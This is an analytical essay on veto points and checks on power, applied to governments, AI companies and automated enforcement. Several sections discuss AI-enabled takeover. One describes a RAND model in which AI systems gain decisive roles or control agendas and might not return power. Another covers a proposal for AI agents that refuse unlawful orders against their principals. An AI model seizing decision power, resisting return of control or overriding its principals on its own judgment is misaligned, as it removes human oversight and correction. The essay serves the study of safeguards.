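Veto points, like competition, restrain powerful companies and governments. A veto point is a person or body, such as a court or a board of directors, that must agree to a decision before it takes effect. Political scientists have counted the veto points in governments for decades to measure how much a leader could change alone. The count is hard to use as a measure of reversibility, because a body that can block a bad decision can usually also block its repeal.

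### When an extra veto adds nothing

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), George Tsebelis set out the theory of "veto players", the people or bodies that must all agree before a policy can change. Some are institutional, such as a president or a second chamber. Others are partisan, such as a party whose votes keep a coalition in office. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when they disagree more, or when the members of a body that votes by majority are more united. *Veto Players*, a textbook chapter on the theory, presents these factors as more informative than labels such as "parliamentary" or "presidential".

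Suppose policies on police surveillance run from 0 (none) to 1 (unlimited), and three veto players prefer 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. If the current policy is 0.5, the player at 0.7 will reject any reduction, and the other two will reject any increase. The same deadlock keeps any policy from 0.2 to 0.7 in place. A policy of 0.9 could change, because all three players would prefer a lower one. Removing the player at 0.4 would leave the deadlocked range the same. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for cases like this, where a player adds no constraint because their preferences lie among those of the others.

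A leader can therefore weaken the restraints on the government without abolishing any of them. If the player at 0.7 retires and the replacement prefers 0.4, the width of the protected range shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, although there are still three veto players.

If each player's ideal policy is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, then with *n* players the lowest is on average 1/(*n* + 1) and the highest *n*/(*n* + 1). The expected range of policies that no unanimous agreement can change is the difference:

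(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

That is 1/3 for two players, 1/2 for three and 2/3 for five. Each addition matters less, because a new player widens the range only if they are more extreme than everyone else. The chance of that is two in three for the third player and one in five for the tenth.

Real preferences aren't independent, since members of the same party tend to agree. But people who agree on policy can still disagree about executive power. Vice President Mike Pence had supported Donald Trump's policies for four years, yet on 6 January 2021 he refused to reject electoral votes for Joe Biden. An analyst who compared the two men's views on taxes or immigration would have treated Pence as absorbed, meaning that he added no further check on Trump. The relevant scale is how much power each person thinks the executive should have, and many people don't reveal their position on it until someone tests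 them.

### How the indices score a government

Four indices of executive constraint are in wide use:

| Index | Basis of the score | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Polity's executive constraints | Researchers judge how far other groups limit the chief executive | 1 (unlimited authority) to 7 (others have equal or greater power) |
| Henisz's political constraints index | A formula based on branches of government and party control | 0 to 1 |
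| Database of Political Institutions' checks measure | Rules for counting veto players from elections and coalitions | 1 upwards |
| V-Dem's legislative and judicial constraints | Country experts' answers, combined by a statistical model | 0 to 1 |

Witold Henisz's index starts from the formula above and lowers the score when one party controls several branches. It also adjusts for divisions within the legislature, because division makes a legislature a stronger check on a president it supports and a weaker check on one it opposes.

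The checks measure gives a country without competitive elections a score of 1. In other countries, it broadly adds a point for each chamber the president doesn't control or each party a coalition needs. It adds another point for an allied party whose economic views are closer to the opposition's.

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts how government institutions behave. Its legislative index covers whether the legislature questions officials in practice, and how likely it or another body would be to investigate an executive that broke the law. Its judicial index covers whether judges rule independently and whether the government obeys them. V-Dem aims for at least five experts on each question. Because some experts are stricter than others, its model estimates each one's standards and reliability, partly from their answers about hypothetical cases,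 and gives a range of uncertainty for the results. V-Dem's *Informe sobre la democracia 2026* (2026) reports that the whole project involves more than 4,200 experts and covers over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories.

Suppose a president's party wins both chambers in a fair election. Henisz's index and the checks measure would usually fall at once, though the legislature has lost no legal power. V-Dem's legislative index would fall only if experts thought the new majority had stopped scrutinising the president. If the president then ignored a court ruling, V-Dem's judicial index should fall, but the checks measure wouldn't change. Anyone can apply the formal rules behind Henisz's index and the checks measure within days of an election and get the same answer. V-Dem's scores are closer to measuring how constrained the president is in practice, but they depend on expert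 opinion, and political scientists dispute how far that drifts over time. Polity's seven-point scale is too coarse to show gradual erosion, and its main public series ends in 2018.

### A legislature that stops asking

beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*, which reproduces V-Dem's latest summary, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in autocracies. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*, almost a quarter of countries were becoming more autocratic, and six of the ten new cases were in Europe and North America. V-Dem found 18 countries moving the other way, including Brazil and Poland.

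The United States lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, and V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) calls the decline the most dramatic in American history. Bummel, who runs the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, reports that legislative constraints were the worst affected and fell to their lowest point in over a century.

Congress could still refuse money, summon officials and impeach the president. The score fell mainly because experts thought Congress was doing less to restrain him. A legislature can resume its scrutiny after one fair election, so this kind of fall is easier to reverse than a constitutional change. V-Dem's 2025 data don't establish whether American elections are fair, because V-Dem says its experts assess election-specific questions only in election years. The American scores on those questions still describe 2024.

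A legislature that stops using a power can also lose it permanently if it no longer has the staff it would need to resume. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has never funded it again.

### Easy to enter, hard to leave

Veto players protect whatever policy is in place, so it matters a great deal who can change it first. Suppose the level of surveillance is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the legislature prefers 0.2 and the president prefers 0.7. If any change needed both to agree, it would stay at 0.3. But if the president can raise it to 0.7 by decree, he can then use his veto to stop the legislature from lowering it again.

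An American president can declare a national emergency alone. Congress can end it early only by passing a resolution, and if the president vetoes that, overriding him takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the votes to override him.

In Poland, the presidential veto did little to stop the Law and Justice party from weakening the courts, but it has greatly hindered the next government's efforts to repair them. The president's legal powers were the same under both governments. While Law and Justice governed, from 2015 to 2023, the president was an ally. He vetoed two of its court bills in 2017 but signed revised versions a few months later. The coalition that replaced the party lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto, and two successive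 presidents aligned with Law and Justice have obstructed the coalition's efforts to undo the changes.

A fall in the number of veto points can mean that a leader has escaped restraint, or that a new government has removed an obstacle left by its predecessor. An increase is just as ambiguous. In 2011 Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority to require the same majority for future changes to basic rules on pensions, taxes and family policy. This restrained later governments, but it also made the party's own choices harder to reverse.

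Whether extra vetoes help on balance depends partly on whether the veto holders give way independently or together. Suppose a seizure of power succeeds only if every veto holder gives way, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. Suppose also that repairing it later requires all of them to consent, and each has an 80% chance of consenting. With one veto holder, the chance of a seizure that nobody repairs is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. With five independent veto holders, the chance of a seizure is about 3% and the chance of repairing it is about 33%, so the chance of a lasting seizure is about 2%.

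Suppose one event, such as a convincing false emergency, has a 10% chance of getting past all the veto holders at once, however many there are. The chance of a lasting seizure of power by that route is 2% with one veto holder and 7% with five, because the extra vetoes don't make the seizure less likely but do make it harder to reverse. AI could make it more likely that veto holders fail together if a legislature, a court and an army all relied on the same company's systems.

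It would be more useful to count separately how many people or bodies must agree before an executive gains a power and how many must agree before it loses that power. In the United States, the president alone can declare a national emergency, but ending one without his cooperation takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber of Congress. A growing difference between the two counts would be a clearer warning than a change in the total.

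### Who could stop an AI company

An AI company faces several possible veto points, which differ in what they can refuse:

| Body | What it can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board | To keep the chief executive or approve a plan | An owner with most of the votes can replace the directors |
| Investors | The next round of money | Others may provide it |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | New chips or rented computing power | Contracts limit them, and they may profit from the company's growth |
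| Regulators | Permission, where the law requires it | No US federal law requires permission to release a frontier model |
| Courts | To allow unlawful conduct | Someone must bring a case, and cases are slow |
| Auditors | A favourable report | The company can often carry on without one |

An auditor is a veto point only if a law or contract requires its approval before an action can go ahead. Otherwise, it provides evidence that others may act on.

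Regulators can have real power over AI companies without any AI law. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. They agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions, including a safety committee with the authority to halt releases.

A supplier's refusal is a much weaker check on a government that can buy elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic challenged the label in court, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department. Having several independent developers protects customers from any one of them, but it also lets a government look for a more willing supplier.

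Oversight also depends on speed. If a ministry uses AI to issue 10,000 decisions a day and a court can review only 100 of them, 99% go unreviewed, even though the court has legal power over all of them. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. This would help them keep up, but if they all bought the same system, they could fail together.

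### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the business, and the board had the legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board, and employees had no vote.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the directors resigned. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

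*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay on AI and political power, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. This definition fits the case better than a list of legal rights does, because OpenAI's board had the right to remove Altman but couldn't make the removal last. Microsoft and the staff had no formal say, but the company could hardly function without them.

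The board's veto may still have had some value. The directors explained their decision badly, and a board with published evidence and a successor whom the staff trusted might have prevailed. Altman also gave up his board seat as part of the settlement and regained it only in March 2024, after an outside law firm's review. It is also unclear which side was restraining an abuse of power, since someone who thought the dismissal reckless could see the staff as a successful check on the board.

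One practical test is whether a refusal still stands three months later, and what consequences the body that refused has faced. The dismissal fails that test. But refusals are rare, and the strongest vetoes may never be used, because nobody proposes what they expect a board or court to reject. A monitor would have to look for plans that a company changed or dropped because it expected a refusal, and outsiders seldom hear about these.

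The employees' influence also depended on OpenAI's need for their work. If AI systems did most of the company's research, a threat to resign would be less effective, even if no legal document changed.

### Four layers of self-policing

In 1788, James Madison doubted that written limits, or "parchment barriers", were enough to stop a branch of government from taking more power. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball applies the question to AI, arguing that power has always depended on the cooperation of many people and may soon need much less of it. Ball works at OpenAI but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

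The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an example of a written limit. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process.

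The Accord isn't a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to develop standards together. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the board committee is supposed to have them fixed, but no outside body can stop the company from releasing its model in the meantime.

The Accord therefore creates no new veto player, as Tsebelis defines the term, outside the companies. The committee inside a company might become one if it can hold up a release against the chief executive's wishes. That seems doubtful at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors. The government has also shown little interest in holding a veto itself. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised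 the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The Accord may still do some good. Staff who want to delay a risky release can cite a promise their chief executive signed, and a company that misleads the public about keeping it could face a consumer-protection case. The text also allows for governments to turn the measures into law later. The promise to hire an outside evaluator adds little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already brought in evaluators by mid-November, but it could matter more at companies that had not.

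The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. These dates make it easy to check whether the bodies exist, but their power will be clear only if one of them objects to something a company badly wants to do.

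### Governments as the main obstacle

Few people or bodies inside an AI company may be able to stop its leader, but the state can. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future. The estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence this century and that AI systems faithfully carry out their controllers' wishes. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

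These figures are one author's judgement, and their ranges are wide. The post describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Their order is more informative than their size, but it depends heavily on how strong a check the government is. If governments stopped 60% of company-led attempts that would otherwise succeed, an 8% risk would imply a 20% risk without them. If they stopped only 30%, the risk would rise from 8% to 14%.

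Forethought's *AGI and World Government* ranks a private company as the least likely kind of AI developer to become a de facto world government, for the same reason: the state starts with far more military and police power. Ajeya Cotra is less reassured in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She expects that militaries could eventually depend wholly on AI to defend them against other countries' AI, and warns that the leading company could gain unprecedented power. A state might then need the company's own systems to confront it. To check the company, officials must also know what it has built, which is hard if it keeps its strongest models internal, and be willing to intervene.

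The two largest routes in the post are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Such a partnership removes the government as an obstacle to the company, along with the risk that the company might refuse to supply the government. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) suggests that the two sides could team up without a conspiracy, because large technology firms and populist movements both distrust regulators and independent courts, for different reasons.

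A partnership between the executive and an AI company can weaken checks on power more than veto player theory predicts. If two of five independent veto players start to act as one, the expected range of protected policies falls only from 2/3 to 3/5. But this calculation holds only if the other three can still refuse. Courts usually rely on the executive to enforce their rulings, and a legislature may rely on the company for the AI it uses to check what the executive is doing. If neither the courts nor the legislature can act without the partners, only one real veto player is left, and the protected range falls to zero.

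Analysts could publish two counts, as with developers whose independence is uncertain, one that treats the government and the company as separate and one that combines them. To judge which count is more accurate, they could record exclusive contracts, government shareholdings and senior staff who move between the government and the company. The best evidence that the two remain separate would be a recent case in which one refused the other something important and the refusal held.

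## How far enforcement depends on human cooperation

Once a decision has passed every veto point, someone still has to carry it out. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials for this, and any of them could refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. Constitutions seldom list these people among the checks on a government, so if machines take over their work, the check disappears without any change in the law.

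Rulers' need for people has also affected who can vote. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why elites gave up power, von Knebel (2026) notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed large armies and the taxes to pay for them. Industrialists' need for educated workers probably helped too. He finds little sign that countries with heavily armed citizens are more democratic. Ordinary people seem to have gained influence mainly by being useful to their rulers, so he worries about automating armies as well as jobs.

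### When soldiers stop obeying

The best-known figures on disobedience come from a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted defections by the security forces only if obedience broke down on a large scale. Such defections occurred in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. In the 94 nonviolent campaigns they could analyse, the odds of success rather than failure were about 46 times as high with defections as without. At that ratio, a campaign with a 33% chance of success without defections would have about a 96% chance with them.

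That doesn't show that defections caused the success. Soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing, and the data include only one peak year for each campaign, so we can't tell from them which came first. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causality. A sample of 94 is also small for such a large estimate.

Other researchers dispute the wider finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, which Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book of the same title made famous. Historians can easily overlook failed nonviolent campaigns, and Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, calculates that adding one to the book's main analysis would, on average, overturn the result. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, add that the book misreported some results. Chenoweth and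 Stephan defended the evidence in a working paper in August. This dispute about nonviolence doesn't settle whether defections matter, but it is a reason to treat the 46 as a rough indication at best.

Most disobedience falls short of changing sides. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) find in *Disaggregating Defection* that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and side-switching are more likely in violent campaigns. A soldier can shirk without organising anything or admitting to it. An AI system that replaced him would probably shirk only if it malfunctioned or someone had designed it to.

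Coups also depend on whether soldiers cooperate. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He treats a coup as a coordination game in which officers try to guess what the others will do. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, from Good Authority, explains that plotters often seize the main radio station because a confident broadcast can persuade the rest of the army that resistance would be minor. But the failure rate is a poor measure of how much the need for soldiers' cooperation limits coups. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that because plotters choose when to move, their success rate reflects how much risk they will accept.

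If an army consisted of AI systems that followed one set of instructions, whoever could change those instructions would command the whole force without having to persuade soldiers to obey. This might protect an elected government from its generals, but it would also make a coup much easier for the people who controlled the instructions.

### How often people obey

Human enforcers have often carried out terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion in Poland told his roughly 500 men that they could be excused from shooting the Jews of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen stepped forward at first, and estimated that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and his troops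 went in anyway.

A few refusals seldom stop a ruler, who can pick loyal units or bring in troops from another region. Refusal has worked mainly when many people wavered at once. In August 1991, officers of a Soviet special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Automating enforcement would therefore remove a safeguard that usually fails but has sometimes worked after courts and legislatures had failed.

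### A committee with two AI members

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, to work out whose agreement a decision needs. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle the outcome if its members agree, and it is minimal if it needs every member to do so. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

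A committee of five people that decides by majority vote has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. If AI systems replace two members, there are still ten coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human. Six contain one AI system and three contain both. The size of the coalitions hasn't changed, so only the third measure would give a warning.

The result also depends on who controls the systems. If an outsider controls both, she needs only one more vote to win, so the three human members must all vote against her to defeat her. If one of those three members controls both, she already has a majority and the other two cannot outvote her.

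This last case is an example of the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. But a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, which contains all five members, so a monitor would have to check the last coalition's size and membership before raising an alarm.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes towards the end state. In the first, which they call disenfranchisement, people lose their place in decisions. In the second, AI systems gain a place, as in the example. In the third, agenda control, AI systems shape the options that people see. If a system cuts 40 proposals down to 3, the committee's five human members still cast every vote, but they never see the other 37. An auditor could test for this by putting back a random sample of the proposals the system rejected and seeing how often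 the committee chose one.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might be unable to recover from the model's end state. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly. If a person controlled the systems, that person would have to agree instead. The model can describe such a loss of power precisely, but it isn't evidence that one is under way. Applying it to a real government also requires knowing who is decisive, which people often disagree about.

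### How many refusals it takes

A similar measure for enforcement is the number of refusals needed to stop an operation. If an operation needs 600 of a police force's 1,000 officers, it fails once 401 refuse. If cameras and drones reduce the requirement to 50, then 951 have to refuse. In general, stopping an operation that needs *m* of *n* available people takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals. Counting officers alone would miss this change, because the force still has 1,000.

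Most operations will still need some people. Drones need mechanics and data centres need technicians, who can also refuse to cooperate or leak information. But there are fewer of them, so a ruler can pay and vet them more carefully. Some may also work for a foreign supplier. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink satellite coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, so one foreign executive could obstruct an operation that Ukraine's forces were willing to carry out.

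Australia's Robodebt scheme reduced the need for human cooperation without any advanced AI. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. Staff had previously looked into mismatches, often by asking employers for payroll records. The automated scheme instead divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits. The system would then calculate a debt, which the recipient had to disprove, sometimes with payslips from years before.

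Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful, and in 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors that the debts were wrong. Under the old process, an officer with doubts could hold up a case by not finishing it, but the new process issued debts whether or not officers agreed. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court. The next year it agreed to repay about A$721 million to some 373,000 people.

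Humans were in charge of the scheme throughout, and a royal commission later severely criticised ministers and senior officials. But the scheme relied less on junior staff, who were the most likely to notice the errors.

### Measures and the data behind them

Staff time per enforcement action would have given an early signal in Australia. In 2016, three years before the government backed down, the number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. If staffing had stayed the same, staff time per notice would have fallen by about 98%. The measure would also give false alarms, because staff time falls just as sharply when a tax office automates refunds that nobody disputes.

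The share of decisions that no person reviews is a better indicator, but governments rarely publish it. The European Union requires online platforms, except the smallest, to report their content-moderation decisions to a public database and say whether they used automation. Britain's register of public-sector algorithms describes what each tool does and how staff oversee it. A register of government systems that combined both kinds of information and counted each system's decisions would be a good start.

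Even when a person reviews each decision, the review may do little to check the AI. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have and how many tasks the AI handles. Of these, a short review time is the hardest to reconcile with careful review. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mostly checking that the person was male. At that rate, one reviewer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. The Israeli military disputed the officers' account and said that analysts examined targets independently.

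Override rates are harder to interpret unless auditors plant known errors among the cases, as in the earlier example of benefit decisions. Appeals are a poor substitute for such tests because few people appeal. The health-policy organisation KFF reports that private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage scheme refused 3.2 million treatment requests in 2023, and that patients appealed against about 12% of the refusals. They won over 80% of those appeals, but this overturned fewer than one in ten of all refusals, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

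Military spending is easier to find. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion. Purchases can precede use by years, which makes them a leading indicator, but the total doesn't show whether a person must approve each strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. That count also doesn't show how much enforcement depends on people, because a police force that uses face recognition may still need as many officers as before.

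It would also help to know how widespread refusals usually have to be before they stop a government. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that could be used to study this. The dataset could help set a threshold for warnings, though it can't provide them itself.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

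Some lawyers propose building AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their principals only within the law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed largely by such agents would be much more prone to tyranny. Punishing officials afterwards may not be enough, because immunity rules often protect governments and their staff. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore calls for governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any power.

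The agents would have legal duties without being legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. Earlier proposals often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because AI models can already read and reason about legal texts with some reliability.

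In some respects, AI agents that refuse unlawful orders could be a better check than people. Nobody could pressure them by threatening their families or offering them a promotion. Testers could also give a system 1,000 simulated unlawful orders, which no one could do with a battalion. If the system refused them all, the testers could be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than about 0.3% of similar orders, provided that it behaved the same way outside the test.

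Copies of one AI system would tend to refuse an order together or not at all. If 1,000 human officers each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, about 100 will refuse, and some of them may warn the public. If 1,000 copies of a model share a single 10% chance of judging the order unlawful, there is a 90% chance that none will refuse and a 10% chance that all will. A human force is unlikely to refuse unanimously. Using several independently developed models would make all-or-nothing outcomes less likely.

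Some of the refusals that people now admire were illegal. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and many northerners refused. An AI system that followed the law would presumably have helped to catch the people who escaped. If a ruler can change the law, such a system constrains the ruler only until the law is changed.

The law is also sometimes unclear. Wisconsin's supreme court held the Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional in 1854, and the US Supreme Court overruled that decision in 1859. An AI system working in Wisconsin between the two rulings would have needed someone to tell it which view to follow. If the executive's own lawyers make that choice, the check may do little to constrain the executive. In 2002, the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard prisoners. Courts are more independent but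 may take years, and letting the developer choose would give a private company a veto over the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI agents could consult lawyers in hard cases, but someone would still have to choose the lawyers.

A government could also retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one. Replacing an army's officers usually takes years and alarms the ones who remain, while a software update might take an afternoon. The system's refusals would therefore be much harder to remove if any change to its legal limits needed approval from a court or a legislative committee. A record of who can update or shut down each system, and whether they can do it alone, is probably the most useful measure for automated enforcement. It is also among the hardest to obtain, because the information is usually in a contract that neither the government nor the supplier has to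 publish.

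## Whether elections can still remove those in power

Even if a leader commands police and soldiers that never refuse an order, voters can end that command by electing someone else. Electoral contestability is how realistic it is for a challenger to displace an incumbent in an election. It can be expressed as the probability that the incumbent would leave office if most voters came to prefer someone else.

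The margin of victory is a poor guide to whether voters can remove a government, because a popular government can win a fair election by 30 points and a ruler who fabricates the count can choose any margin. Voters can have this power even if they rarely change the government. Botswana's voters kept the same party in office from independence in 1966 until 2024, when they voted it out and it left office. Fair procedure on polling day is not enough to show that voters have this power, because officials can count the votes honestly after a campaign in which only one side could reach the public.

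### Real elections on a tilted field

In 2002 the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way used the term "competitive authoritarianism" for regimes in which elections are the real route to power but the incumbent has an unfair advantage. The opposition can win, but the incumbent uses state money, friendly media and pliable officials to make winning much harder. Such rulers sometimes lose, as Malaysia's governing coalition did in 2018 after 61 years in power.

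Suppose a challenger's support varies around 50% from one election to the next, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If she needs 50% to win, she wins half the time. If the incumbent's advantages mean that she needs 53%, she wins 27% of the time, and if she needs 60%, only 2%. It takes many elections to detect a small advantage from results alone. An incumbent would win three elections in a row 38% of the time with the 3-point advantage and 13% of the time without it.

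### Are incumbents getting harder to remove?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for a global decline in facts that take little judgement to record, such as whether the ruling party lost. They found that ruling parties lost increasingly often between 1980 and 2000, with no clear trend afterwards. Winners' shares of votes and seats, if anything, fell. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They seriously tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, again with no clear trend. More journalists went to jail, but since about 2008 fewer have been murdered.

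Over the past decade, by contrast, the average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House, which rely on experts, fell modestly. V-Dem's statistical model assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If news coverage made all the experts gloomier together, then

measured change = true change + change in shared bias,

and the scores alone couldn't separate the two. Little and Meng accept that countries such as Hungary and Venezuela had become less democratic, and that leaders elsewhere might be using subtler methods. But they argue that even subtle methods are meant to keep leaders in office, so they should show up in election results.

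A steady rate of incumbent defeat doesn't establish that the field stayed level. Suppose incumbents who used to win half their elections become 3 points less popular but also tilt the field 3 points in their favor. They still win half, although contestability has fallen. A change of government also doesn't prevent later democratic decline. V-Dem's record decline for the United States followed an election that the ruling party lost.

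V-Dem researchers replied that the answer depends on what counts as democracy, since election results give little information about free speech or independent courts. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues took a middle course in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, using only observable facts to predict the experts' scores, and found a later and milder decline than some of the original indices show. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* sided with the sceptics, arguing that disappointed observers had mistaken the end of democracy's expansion for a retreat.

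Researchers have found little evidence that pessimistic experts are skewing democracy scores. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, used repeated surveys about American democracy and found that experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, examined the question among V-Dem's own experts. Comparing pessimistic experts with optimistic ones can show whether mood affects scores, but it can't rule out a shift that all of them share.

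The dispute is about the world average. Both sides agree that some countries are backsliding, as Little and Meng (2024) write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*. Anyone monitoring reversibility needs to know which ones, but Little and Meng warn against using their own index to rate individual countries, so expert scores are hard to replace. A fall in those scores is more convincing if it can be traced to specific events.

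### How often countries recover

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, counted how often countries recovered from declines of at least 0.10 on V-Dem's electoral index, which runs from 0 to 1. They classed a decline as a "democratic turnaround" if a rise of at least 0.10 began within five years of its end. Of the 204 declines that ended between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) turned around, and 93% of those turnarounds restored or improved the earlier level. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 declines (70%) have turned around.

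The 70% figure is probably too high. Another 40 declines were still under way in 2022, and long declines are more likely to be among them. If none of those turned around, the recent rate would be 32 of 86, or 37%. The count also includes autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed again. V-Dem finds that 54% of democracies that broke down in the last 30 years recovered.

Few of these recoveries have lasted. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, studied countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, about four in five held their recovered level for five years. Of the 21 recoveries since then, only two did, although five were too recent to judge. Those two, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The test is strict, because a country fails it if its score drops by more than 0.05, half the drop that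 Nord and colleagues require to count a decline. The two studies are still compatible, because voters and protesters have often reversed a decline but seldom made the recovery last.

All these rates come from a period when rulers needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If automation removes that need, the rates may overstate the chance of recovery.

### Hungary and Poland

On 12 April 2026, Hungarian voters ended 16 years of rule by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, even though V-Dem had classed the country as an electoral autocracy for years. According to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, while Fidesz and its ally won 38.6% and 52 seats.

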